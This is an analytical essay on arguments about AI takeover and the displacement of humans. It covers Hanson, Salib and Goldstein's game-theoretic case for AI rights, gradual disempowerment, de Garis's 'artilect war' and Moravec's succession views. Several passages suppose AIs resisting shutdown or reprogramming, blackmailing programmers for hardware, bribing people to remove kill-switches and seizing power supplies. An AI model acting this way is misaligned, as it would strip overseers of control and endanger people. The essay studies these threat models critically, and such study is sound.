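Robin Hanson proposed protecting humans through laws they share with robots, which would not require people to control the robots' motives. The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes the main passage of his 2009 blog post. He compared living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson argued that humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots used the same law with people as they used to keep peace among themselves.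 Humans' "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich society.

This retirement resembles Albus's more than Moravec's, because it depends on property instead of votes. Under it, Exes might leave humans alone because a robot that let others rob people would weaken a rule that protected its own property.

Hanson's argument fails if robots can deny humans the protection of the law without endangering each other. People have often done this to minorities. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which used the threat of prosecution to extort money from the wealthiest Jewish merchants. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business in Portugal, because they could not recover a debt from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned. Breaking the rules for one group damaged the whole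 economy, as Hanson's argument implies, but this did not protect the victims.

### Would trade keep the peace?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want to give AIs a reason to keep the law. They assume that some AIs will have goals that humans don't want, whereas Moravec hoped to build the right motives in. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and the owner will usually want to switch off or reprogram one with the wrong goals. An AI that can plan will expect this and has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these illustrative payoffs:

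| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans don't attack** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains more by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking a hostile one brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace.

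Promising not to switch AIs off would not reliably prevent conflict between them and humans. Such a right would help AIs only by making humans worse off, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it when it became a burden. A contract not to attack would be no more reliable, since an attack might leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. The AI would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could confiscate what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who harmed it.

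In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack can happen only once, but trade can continue indefinitely, and each side gains 3 from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start.

The model ignores that people usually value a gain now more than the same gain later. Salib and Goldstein suggest that allowing for this would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but it can also mean that no number is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the two sides would need to make at least 84 trades a year for peace to be worth more than 5,000.

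Peace also depends on trust. Once trade is valuable enough, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. War therefore remains possible in the model even when both sides would gain more from trade. Salib and Goldstein cite a survey of research on humans which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also mention that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. However, neither group in those cities could copy itself at will or do without human labour, as self-reproducing machines might.

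Salib and Goldstein recognise that their proposal requires people to have something to sell. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is better than humans at every job. If it is short of computer chips, it may still hire people to maintain its servers, because using its own chips for this would leave fewer for finding primes. If it is short of energy, it has no reason to hire them, because people need energy too and use it less efficiently. It would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve. Land creates the same weakness in the argument from comparative advantage.

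Contract and property rights may therefore make conquest less likely but displacement easier, because they would let machines legally acquire resources and use them to expand. Salib and Goldstein note that AIs might trade with people just to obtain resources, which would protect people only until the AIs had acquired those resources. If human labour was worthless by then, people who had sold everything would have no further protection.

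Perhaps for this reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that humans have. They oppose a right to reproduce, because AIs could copy themselves so easily that they would soon outnumber humans many times over and could act together. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and to general privacy. They take no firm position on votes, but point out that foreign companies cannot vote, yet governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. Their plan thus requires a government able and willing to keep enforcing limits on how many AIs there are and how capable they become.

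### Why would the government still listen?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that governments would remain willing to keep humans in charge. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. AI could gradually remove that need, without any machine planning to take power.

People have economic influence because they earn and spend most of the money. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. If AI replaced workers, they would lose that influence along with their wages. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect competition to push companies into letting AI make decisions without human approval. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make it harder for employers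 to keep using humans.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect harmful ideas to spread more freely once culture no longer needs people to carry it, since AI could write, recommend and repeat ideas that ruined the people who adopted them. They give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an erratic and hostile personality called Sydney. People shared the conversations online, the text entered the training data of later AI systems, and users could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of text. The harm was small, but AI systems had helped to preserve behaviour that their makers did not want.

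The argument about the state bears most directly on Moravec's plan. Governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes, do administrative work and fight, which gave rulers reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less to fear from its people. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and predicted protests before they began.

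Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live mainly on outside income such as oil money. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Moravec had used such states as an encouraging example. He admired Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for using oil wealth to give their citizens health care, education and undemanding jobs while foreigners did much of the work.

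The oil states are partial evidence for both arguments. They show that a government can provide well for its citizens without relying on their labour. But hereditary rulers govern all three countries, so these cases do not show that citizens can keep control by voting. The rulers also still need human soldiers and officials, whereas a fully automated state would not.

Retired people in present democracies are a better example for Moravec's case. They neither work nor fight, yet they vote and governments pay them. However, the officials who send out the pensions and the police who enforce the tax laws are also people, and most of them expect to retire. Replacing them with machines would remove this shared interest in keeping pensions paid. Pensions would then depend on machines obeying the voters, which is the same problem as with the built-in laws.

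Companies might also change how people vote. Moravec predicted that companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He described this as a way to sell things, but he also expected taxes, set by voters, to be the companies' biggest expense. A company that could steer what people buy could probably also persuade some of them to vote for lower company taxes. Voters could ban political persuasion in the built-in law, but they would have to do so before the companies became good at it, and the ban would have to distinguish politics from ordinary advertising.

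Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution may weaken the people it supports. A government depends on the citizens who fund it, and that dependence would reverse if it paid them out of AI profits. A pension would solve the economic problem, but it would also give the state more power over people at a time when they were losing influence over it.

They still recommend taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems can own, which is nearly the opposite of Salib and Goldstein's proposal. But they regard these measures mostly as stopgaps. A country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens could fall behind one that didn't, so the strongest economies might be those where people had the least influence. Like Moravec, they think the remedy needs international agreement.

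People might lose influence in this way without becoming poor, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because machines have outbid them for land and energy. The mechanisms they describe make relative disempowerment more plausible than absolute. For people to become that poor, governments would also have to stop protecting their property and pensions, or let prices rise until these no longer covered basic needs. A government that no longer needed its citizens could do that, but supporting them might cost it very little in a rich machine economy.

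The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would resist these changes. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* counts only the feedback that makes matters worse and neglects the movements, political conflicts and changes of opinion that could slow AI or redirect it. Beliefs about the future can also change it. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widespread belief that AI will make people powerless could lead them to resist, making that outcome less likely.

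This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Neither they nor Jedlička shows whether this influence would overcome the opposition.

People would have the most power to secure their pensions, shares and votes before the machines were ready, when the danger was also easiest to dismiss. The unions that Moravec admired could win shorter hours because a factory without workers produced nothing. Strikes and mutinies would lose their force once robots did the work and the fighting. Jedlička thinks the expectation of such machines could cause a social upheaval before anyone has built them. People who wanted to stop the machines would then oppose those who wanted to build them.

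## Why did Hugo de Garis expect a war instead?

Hugo de Garis thought that people who wanted to build machines far more intelligent than any human would fight a war with people who wanted to stop them, and that billions would die. De Garis was an Australian-born researcher who worked on artificial brains in Belgium, Japan, the United States and China. He called such machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects", and argued that nobody could be sure they would stay friendly. Some people would therefore rather kill the builders than take the risk, and the builders would see this coming and arm themselves. The main war in his forecast is between humans, and it begins before any artilect has tried to take over.

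De Garis developed the argument over almost twenty years. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989, he divided humanity into Cosmists, who want artilects built, and "Terras", who don't. *The Artilect War* (2001), an early version of the book he published in 2005, renamed the second group Terrans and described how the two sides might come to fight. In a 2008 conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, he described a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains.

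### Why nobody could promise a friendly machine

In 1989 de Garis accepted that engineers would build fairly intelligent, entirely obedient machines. He worried about what he called "Darwinian" artilects, machines clever enough to redesign themselves by making random changes and keeping the ones that worked.

The machine needs a standard to judge whether a change has worked. It can judge a new camera by whether it sees better, but it has no higher standard for judging a change to its highest ones. De Garis thought the only test left might be survival, as in biology. Concern for humans would then last only if it helped a machine survive. A machine that cared about anything would have good reason to avoid this by leaving its highest standards alone. His argument therefore applies best to machines that take risks with their own motives or change them by accident.

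By 2001 de Garis had a second reason, from his own work. The human brain has about a quadrillion connections, and he doubted that anyone could design something so complex from a blueprint. Engineers would have to evolve it by making random changes to circuits, testing them and keeping the best. He built his own circuits this way and usually didn't try to understand them. An engineer who works this way knows how a circuit behaved in the tests but not what it will do elsewhere. For this reason he dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. The same objection applies to Moravec's plan to build corporate law into the machines' motives.

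The test of survival also affects how many machines there are. In nature, failed variants die. But an artilect need never age, and de Garis doubted that an artilect's offspring would let its parent switch it off as a failed experiment. If the offspring refused, every experiment would add another immortal machine using scarce resources. Suppose each machine tries one variant a year, nine variants in ten are worse than their parents, and no machine dies. After ten years, one machine has become 1,024, and about 920 of them are worse than their parents.

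De Garis saw three solutions. The machines could limit their experiments and so stop improving, replace old versions with new ones, or migrate into space to find more resources. Migration would only delay the problem. Even at the speed of light, the volume of space the machines could reach would grow only with the cube of the time, so a population that doubled every year would eventually outgrow it.

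De Garis comes closest to the displacement argument here, since his machines multiply until they run short of materials. But Moravec's robot companies price people out without meaning to, while de Garis described a conquest, suggesting that the artilects might decide to remove humans to reduce the "ecological load." His later versions rely less on scarcity and more on the artilects' contempt for humans, whom they regard as people regard mosquitoes.

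### From household robots to a first strike

People who feared this outcome would want to ban artilects. In 1989 de Garis expected a ban to fail because no world government would exist in time to enforce it, and because each military power would fear that its rivals were building smarter "soldier robots". In 2001 he named the United States and China as the likely rivals and gave commercial pressure as another reason. He expected intelligent machines to become the mainstay of the world economy and almost every institution to want its own computers "just a little smarter".

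De Garis expected household robots to bring the issue to the public. Owners would replace their cleaning and teaching robots every few years, as they had replaced personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s, and would notice each time that the new model understood them better. He thought people would grow more uneasy but put up with it until something went badly wrong. He suggested that a household robot might poison its owners' drinks, or that a network of artilects might blackmail its programmers into giving it more hardware.

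Voters would then demand a limit on machine intelligence, and the United Nations would probably try to impose one. A country that depended on selling robots might refuse, since Japan, for example, would lose its customers if it obeyed the limit and Korea or China did not. De Garis expected further accidents to persuade even these countries, and every government would probably become officially Terran. By then Terran extremists would have sabotaged laboratories and assassinated executives, and the police would be spying on suspected Cosmists in their homes.

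In the 2001 version, a few hundred Cosmists respond by leaving Earth and setting up a laboratory inside an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order. There they build artilects and weapons, the latter perhaps microscopic robots that reproduce and eat the Earth's plants. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other, and the stand-off ends in war.

The 2008 version leaves out the asteroid. De Garis had wanted a world government in 1989 so that somebody could enforce a ban, and he now thought one would probably exist by the middle of the century. In this scenario, the Terrans seize the world government in a coup and begin to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgs, expecting to kill millions. The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments and are ready to strike back.

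De Garis distinguished this "artilect war" from a "species dominance war", in which humans would fight the machines themselves. He expected Terrans to fight the first war to avoid the second. He gave the Terrans at least an even chance against other humans but no chance against advanced artilects.

The artilect war can happen only if progress is slow enough. De Garis called the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the point where it grows explosively the "climbing time". If this lasted less than about five years, people would not have time to form hostile camps, and the only possible war would be against the machines. He thought ten years would be long enough for an artilect war, and he expected the climb to begin no earlier than 2030 and to last for decades. A sudden intelligence explosion like the one I. J. Good described would therefore prevent de Garis's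 war, but it would not make people safer.

### The third camp

Readers of de Garis's articles complained that he had overlooked people who would want to become artilects. He replied in the 2001 manuscript that he had considered a third camp but had grouped them with the Cosmists, partly to keep the story simple and partly because Terrans would see no difference.

To support the second reason, he estimated that the human brain handles about 10¹⁶ bits a second. A few cubic centimetres of artificial brain would handle about 10³⁹ if each atom could store one bit and change it in a millionth of a billionth of a second. Somebody with such an implant would do only one part in 10²³ of their processing with the original brain, and de Garis called such a person an "artilect in human disguise". These figures measure raw speed under extreme assumptions about hardware. De Garis observed in 2008 that the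 fastest supercomputers had nearly matched his figure for the brain but were still far from intelligent.

Some Cyborgs hoped to prevent the war by having everyone become an artilect, which would leave no Terrans to object. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading who also expected machines to take over, held a similar view. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* reported in December 2000 that he saw turning people into cyborgs as humanity's only hope.

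De Garis called this hope naive because it would work only if everybody changed at the same rate. He expected millions of people to refuse, and imagined a mother who gives her baby an implant and finds that she has in effect killed it. Since the implants could be invisible, Terrans would come to suspect even people who looked normal. By 2008 he thought that the presence of Cyborgs in daily life would make the Terrans attack sooner. But his argument assumes that implants would overwhelm the brain at once. People might get used to modest ones, as they have to pacemakers, and he admitted that this way of avoiding war was harder to judge than the others.

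### Testing the forecast of billions dead

De Garis called the war's result "gigadeath", meaning billions of deaths. He got the figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. The 2008 paper puts the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, then extends the line to billions by the late twenty-first century.

The table dates each earlier war by the year it ended and extrapolates from those three points to a war in 2090, but very different trend lines can fit three points.

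| Assumption | Deaths in a major war in 2090 |
|---|---|
| Deaths rise by the same number each year as between 1815 and 1945 | 105 to 210 million |
| Deaths rise by the same percentage each year as between 1815 and 1945 | 4 to 17 billion |
| Deaths rise by the same percentage each year as between 1918 and 1945 | 7 to 570 billion |

De Garis's figure requires the second or third assumption, and either can produce more deaths than there are people alive today. A trend that leads to an impossible result must change at some point, and the graph doesn't show where. In 2001 he also gave a total of 200 million people killed for political reasons in the twentieth century, and in 2008 he gave 300 million. Those totals include purges and genocides over a hundred years, so they can't extend a graph of single wars.

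Even a reliable graph of this kind would show only how deadly a major war would be if one broke out. The second assumption implies that a major war in 2026 would kill about 600 million to 1.8 billion people, but no war on the scale of the Second World War has happened since 1945.

De Garis's 1989 essay had already mentioned that a large nuclear war could kill billions of people, and weapons are unlikely to become less destructive by the end of this century. He therefore didn't need the graph to show that a war could kill that many, but he still had to show that people would choose to fight.

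### What would each side have to believe?

The Terran attack would be a preventive war, which one side starts because it expects to be weaker later. Whether attacking makes sense depends on what the Terrans believe about the alternatives.

Let *N* be the number of people alive, *W* the number who would die in the war, *p* the chance that the Terrans win it, and *q* the chance that artilects would exterminate humanity if somebody built them. Assume for now that the Cosmists will certainly build artilects unless the Terrans defeat them. The expected number of deaths is then

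- *qN* if the Terrans wait, and
- *W* + (1 − *p*)*q*(*N* − *W*) if they attack.

Attacking saves lives on average only if

*q* > *W* / (*pN* + (1 − *p*)*W*).

The case for starting the war weakens as gigadeath becomes more certain. With a population of 8 billion and de Garis's even odds of winning, the Terrans should attack even if they put the danger from artilects at just over 0.1 per cent, provided the war would kill only 4 million people. If it would kill 4 billion, they should attack only if they put the danger above 67 per cent.

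Terrans might still accept billions of deaths if they thought extinction was worse than the deaths of everyone alive because it would also prevent future generations. If they counted extinction as ten times worse, the probability of extinction needed to justify a war that killed 4 billion would fall from 67 to about 10 per cent.

The Terrans might also attack because they expected an easy victory, as they do in the 2008 version. But then the Cosmists could prevent the war by showing their weapons early. In the 2001 version, the Cosmists keep them secret until the Terrans discover the colony, so the weapons can't deter anyone before then. De Garis compared the stand-off that follows to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. That precedent is awkward for him because those two countries never fought a nuclear war.

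The calculation also assumed that the Cosmists would build an artilect if there were no war. Suppose they had only an even chance of doing so, and the Terrans had an even chance of losing a war, after which the Cosmists would build artilects. The war would then kill *W* people without making artilects any less likely.

The Terrans must also believe that a victory would last, but de Garis expected new Cosmists to appear in each generation and fight again, perhaps several times, until they won. Terrans who agreed with him would be fighting only for a delay, and they might lose less by negotiating for one.

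The Cosmists would have to believe that the Terrans might attack them whatever they did. Weapons they built for protection would then look to the Terrans like preparations for an attack. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar trap between humans and AIs, but here both sides are human.

De Garis might answer that people don't decide whether to go to war by comparing expected deaths. He thought Terrans would instinctively fear anything as alien as an artilect and would accept no risk of extinction, however small, while Cosmists would treat building artilects as a religion.

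De Garis's own evidence suggests that many people would accept some risk. At the end of his talks, he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. The votes usually ranged from 60–40 in favor to 60–40 against. He took the even split as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be, but it also means about half the listeners were willing to take the chance. He also reported that most people felt torn, and people who can see both sides seem unlikely to kill for either.

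People who attend a lecture on artilects may not be typical of the public, and in 2001 de Garis expected most people to side with the Terrans once the danger was close. That would make a quick Terran victory more likely, an outcome he had dismissed because he thought both sides would recognise the issue in roughly equal numbers and have time to prepare.

### Could the Cosmists simply leave?

Because the war would be so destructive, both sides have reason to seek a compromise. The obvious one is for the Cosmists to build their artilects elsewhere. In 1989 de Garis suggested that ships might carry whole populations of Cosmist scientists to a distant planet, where they alone would suffer the consequences. But he also pointed out that the artilects could come back.

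In the 2001 manuscript, emigration has become a cause of the war. The Terrans vow to destroy any colony that declares independence, because distance wouldn't protect them from it. De Garis thought that if the Cosmists fled, the billions of people on Earth would eventually build something to catch them, such as a missile that accelerates faster than a human crew could survive. He wasn't certain of this, and wrote that the scenario in which the Cosmists get away and their artilects then leave the solar system "might just be the one that happens in reality".

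Moravec had also proposed sending enhanced humans into space. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*, the computer scientist Hal Finney (1997) compared Moravec's forecast with de Garis's. He found them somewhat alike, since in both the advanced machines end up in space. But he understood Moravec to expect a period of stability, in which the machines left Earth alone while their abilities matured. De Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists at once, so the Cosmists would need weapons as fast as they could make them.

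The two forecasts differ mainly in what Earth does while it is still stronger. In the earlier example, the Exes need about eleven years to catch up with Earth's industry. Moravec's stability requires people on Earth not to attack during those years, whereas de Garis's Terrans would see them as their last chance to win. Whether people would wait or attack depends on how much they trust the emigrants. Even emigrants who could be trusted to keep the peace could not vouch for machines whose behaviour they can't predict.

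### Could both sides agree on a limit?

The other possible bargain is an agreed limit on machine intelligence, with inspectors to check that everyone complies. In *March of the Machines*, Warwick (1997) called for something similar, an urgent "anti-proliferation treaty".

De Garis gave two reasons why a limit would fail. Countries that broke it would gain an advantage over those that kept it, as in his example of Japan. And if people could build artilects in their basements, a government could enforce the limit only by becoming something like a police state.

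De Garis weakened the second reason later in the same chapter by saying that isolated individuals probably could not get the equipment, which is why his Cosmists need a wealthy secret organisation. If building artilects requires rare equipment and a large staff, inspectors can look for both, and each country can check that its rivals are complying with a limit. The limit would become much harder to enforce if the equipment later became cheap and small.

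Inspection would not give Cosmists a reason to accept a permanent limit, which would take away the only thing they want. They might accept a temporary one, particularly if both sides used the time to learn how to predict what artilects would do. De Garis gave similar advice in 2001. He thought it was too early to stop research, because robots less intelligent than humans would free people from dull and dangerous work, but he wanted humanity to be ready to decide whether to continue once machines came close to surpassing human intelligence.

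### Objections from de Garis's critics

Warwick agreed with de Garis about the danger but not about the remedy. Others, such as the roboticist Chris Malcolm, thought there was no danger. In *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000), Malcolm set out to explain why it was "silly" to think that machines would replace humans as the dominant form of life, and was surprised that so many educated people took the idea seriously. If Malcolm is right, the danger the Terrans fear is imaginary. This would not in itself prevent the war, since people can fight over imagined dangers, but it would make persuasion an easier remedy than emigration or inspection.

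Several people who wrote to de Garis thought engineers could keep artilects harmless. One suggested putting a bomb inside each machine, and another said machines could not fire missiles unless somebody gave them the means. De Garis replied that nobody could destroy a worldwide network of machines without wrecking the economy that depended on it. He added that a clever enough artilect could bribe people to remove the bomb or hand over the weapons, perhaps by offering a cure for cancer.

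Another correspondent observed that humans had evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them. De Garis answered that people slaughter cows and pigs without a thought. Neither example quite fits. Great apes are endangered partly because people clear their forests, usually with no wish to harm them. This is closer to displacement than to de Garis's forecast.

### The disputes over pausing AI

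The public disputes of 2025 and 2026 over pausing AI concern de Garis's main question of whether anyone should build machines more capable than people. Companies and governments that might agree to stop are afraid that their rivals will carry on, an obstacle he described in 1989. Some of those who warn about the technology are also building it, as he was.

But the two sides differ from de Garis's camps. People who want a pause generally ask for laws and treaties, not for the death of AI developers. Few opponents of a pause say that a godlike machine would be worth human extinction. They more often promise medical advances, economic growth or national security.

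De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans both accept that artilects might exterminate humanity but disagree about whether creating them is worth that risk. People who argue about a pause, by contrast, mostly disagree about how great the danger is and whether a pause would reduce it. Better evidence and reliable inspection could narrow that disagreement but would do little to reconcile a Cosmist with a Terran.

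De Garis himself could not reconcile the two views. He wrote in 2001 that he was a Terran in public, because he wanted people to have the chance to stop the Cosmists, and a Cosmist in private, because he thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity never built artilects.

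## Did the writers regard the end of human dominance as a loss?

Hans Moravec did not regard the end of human dominance as a loss. He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children and believed people should be content to leave the world to them. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his summary of *Robot*, he accepted that the machines might quickly "displace us from existence". He recommended giving them every advantage and bowing out "when we can no longer contribute". The computer scientist Marvin Minsky took a similar view. The physicist Roger Penrose found parts of Moravec's vision horrific, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum compared Moravec's book to *Mein Kampf*.

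Moravec claimed that machines would replace humans, that they would carry on what humans value, and that people should therefore welcome them. His texts tend not to separate these claims. Machines could replace humans without sharing any human values, since they would need only money to outbid people for land. They could also carry on human science and art while everyone then alive starved, in which case those people would have little reason to welcome them.

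### What makes a machine a child?

In *Mind Children*, Moravec called the machines humanity's "artificial progeny" and compared those of the 1980s to newborns, which need constant care. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines would grow from people, learn their skills and "share our goals and values". They would have no human genes, but Moravec thought culture was replacing genes as the carrier of inheritance. By that standard, a robot that had learned everything from people would be as much their descendant as a child.

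In *Superhumanism*, his 1995 profile of Moravec for *Wired*, Charles Platt described suggesting to him that the machines would bring about humanity's demise. Moravec answered that they would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) wrote that, depending on one's point of view, humanity would have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. These outcomes are very different for the people involved, who would survive a transformation but would be outlived by a successor, as parents are by their children.

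Some of Moravec's other reasons for welcoming the machines don't depend on the family comparison. He asked Platt whether anyone wanted thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera", and expected minds without human limits to have far more interesting lives. He also thought that a comet, an incurable disease or a change in the Sun would eventually destroy humans in their present form. This is a good reason to build machines that could survive or prevent such a disaster, but not to let them replace people before it happens.

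### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec did not want to spend a long life listening to machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, he described how people might join the machines. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient presses a button that switches between the brain tissue and the program. If she notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the program is running a new body.

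Whether the patient survives this depends on what a person is. *Pattern Identity*, a critique of uploading, explains that Moravec defined a person as a pattern and process, which could continue in a different material. He contrasted this with "body identity", the view that a person is defined by the material itself. According to Platt, Moravec made a similar argument in high school, when he asked another student to imagine replacing human neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and to say when the humanness would disappear.

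Something may still disappear even though nobody can name the exact point at which it does. Nobody can say which grain's removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap, but a person who keeps removing grains will eventually have no heap left.

The button is also a weak test. Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, suggested that the patient might not notice losing a small part of her brain, and would become less able to notice as she lost more. Her report that she felt fine wouldn't settle the matter, because a program that perfectly reproduced her brain's signals would say the same whether or not it felt anything.

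Copying raises another difficulty, because Moravec accepted that the same program could run on two machines and thought a faithful copy was as good as the original. Suppose a woman sends a copy of herself into space and stays on Earth, where robot companies then price her out of food. The woman on Earth starves, even though, on Moravec's theory, she survives as the copy.

Even a successful upload might not remain the same person for long. Moravec expected uploaded people to think a thousand times faster, enlarge their memories and exchange parts of their minds with others. In the long run, he wrote, they would remember mostly other people's experiences, and life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. In an article that circulated on a mailing list, he concluded that it made "no ultimate difference" whether machines carried on the human heritage alone or together with uploaded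 people. Both would be "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves" and would change until nobody could tell them apart.

This conclusion undermines much of the comfort that Moravec offered. Uploading would preserve individuals only for a while, and if the universe shapes the result, the machines will not keep human values indefinitely. Moravec could answer that biological descendants would change too, but they would probably change much more slowly. If each generation kept 99 per cent of the previous generation's values, about 37 per cent would remain after 100 generations. That would take 2,500 years with human generations of 25 years, but just over eight years with machines that redesigned themselves every month.

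### Minsky's objection to "us" and "them"

Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought people would turn into machines by repairing themselves. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he expected them to replace worn-out organs first and eventually the whole brain.

Marvin Minsky thought the brain needed replacing because it learns so slowly. In the experiments he cited, people retained no more than about two bits of information a second. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would acquire about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. An artificial brain might think a million times faster, so half a minute would seem as long as a year to it. Engineers would not have to copy every detail of the brain, because its larger systems are insensitive to most of what happens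 inside the smaller ones.

Minsky saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us", because people themselves would be changing. He adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children" and answered the question in his title, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", with "Yes, but they will be our children."

This answer covers only people who become machines. If Minsky is right about identity, someone who replaces his brain piece by piece might survive as a machine, but that doesn't help people who can't afford food because robot companies have outbid them. Minsky's informal polls also suggest that many people would not choose to convert. At least three-quarters of his audiences seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, and some people asked whether living for five hundred years would be boring. The enthusiasts were his scientist friends, who had problems they wanted centuries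 to solve. Minsky found the majority's attitude worrying and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous.

Minsky recognised that somebody would have to decide how many mind-children to make and what they should be like. He asked who that should be but left the question open. He thought traditional ethics was little help because it concentrated on individuals and neglected larger things such as cultures and sciences. He ended by saying that people owe their minds to all the creatures that struggled through evolution, and must make sure that this work does not end in "meaningless waste".

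Many people could accept that duty but disagree about what would count as waste. They might disagree, for example, about whether a civilisation of machines that made great discoveries but felt nothing would be a waste.

### Would the successors be conscious?

Penrose's review was mainly about this possibility. He distinguished three views of the mind and complained that Moravec had assumed the first without telling readers it was controversial.

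| View | Could a computer do everything a brain does? | Would it be conscious? | Result of a machine takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI, Moravec's view | Yes | Yes | Conscious machines rule |
| The philosopher John Searle's view | Yes | No | Machines that feel nothing rule |
| Penrose's own view | No | No | Computers never become capable enough to take over |

Searle's view is the most troubling for anyone who wants to welcome the machines. If he is right, they could outdo people at every task and replace humanity without being conscious of anything. People who gave up their bodies, as Moravec suggested, would then be destroying themselves to make room for these machines. Somebody who thought Moravec and Searle equally likely to be right would have to accept an even chance of this.

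Moravec answered that a robot which understood human behaviour could act as if it were conscious and say that it was. Platt summarised his point by asking how anyone could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it says it is and seems to be. But nobody could prove that it was conscious either. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid mistreating such robots, since they might be able to suffer, but a poor reason to let them replace beings who certainly can feel.

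Penrose expected people to keep providing society's guidance and motivation, because he thought computers would never achieve genuine understanding. His view is more reassuring about human dominance than about jobs, since a machine could undercut a person's wage without understanding the job as that person does.

### Weizenbaum's comparison with *Mein Kampf*

Weizenbaum's objection to Moravec's *Mind Children* did not depend on whether anyone could build the machines it described. Platt reported his complaint that the book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, but did not give his reasons. Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923 to Jewish parents and left Nazi Germany in 1936. At MIT he wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he later became a prominent critic of artificial intelligence.

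In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen first published in German in 2000, Weizenbaum said he worried about what happens when people accept a degrading picture of human beings. The Nazis had described Jews as vermin, which helped make mass murder seem legitimate. Minsky called the brain a "meat machine", and Moravec, as Weizenbaum read him, thought the essence of a person was information and despised the body. Weizenbaum did not think Moravec was a Nazi, but he feared that people who accepted such descriptions would find the end of humanity bearable. He also saw the fantasy of a perfect new man in both Nazism and Moravec's work, and in Moravec's version no humans would be left at the end.

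Pörksen objected that people had long compared the heart to a pump, apparently without becoming crueller. Weizenbaum agreed that such comparisons were useful in science but rejected the claim that a person is nothing more than an information-processing system.

The comparison with *Mein Kampf* is unfair to Moravec in an important way, because the Nazis set out to persecute people, whereas Moravec wanted to provide them with pensions. Weizenbaum also offered no evidence that people who think of the brain as a computer treat others worse. But he did identify an assumption behind much of Moravec's optimism, which is that only the information in a person matters. Someone who accepts this can see the disappearance of humans as a transfer of that information to another medium, while someone who also values human bodies and relationships will see a loss.

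Weizenbaum argued instead that every person is the product of an individual life in a particular society. A machine would have a different history, so it could never be human, however much it looked like a person. This argument applies better to robots than to uploaded people, who would remember a human childhood. It also doesn't show that robots would be worth less than humans, because a robot could be different from a human and still be worth as much.

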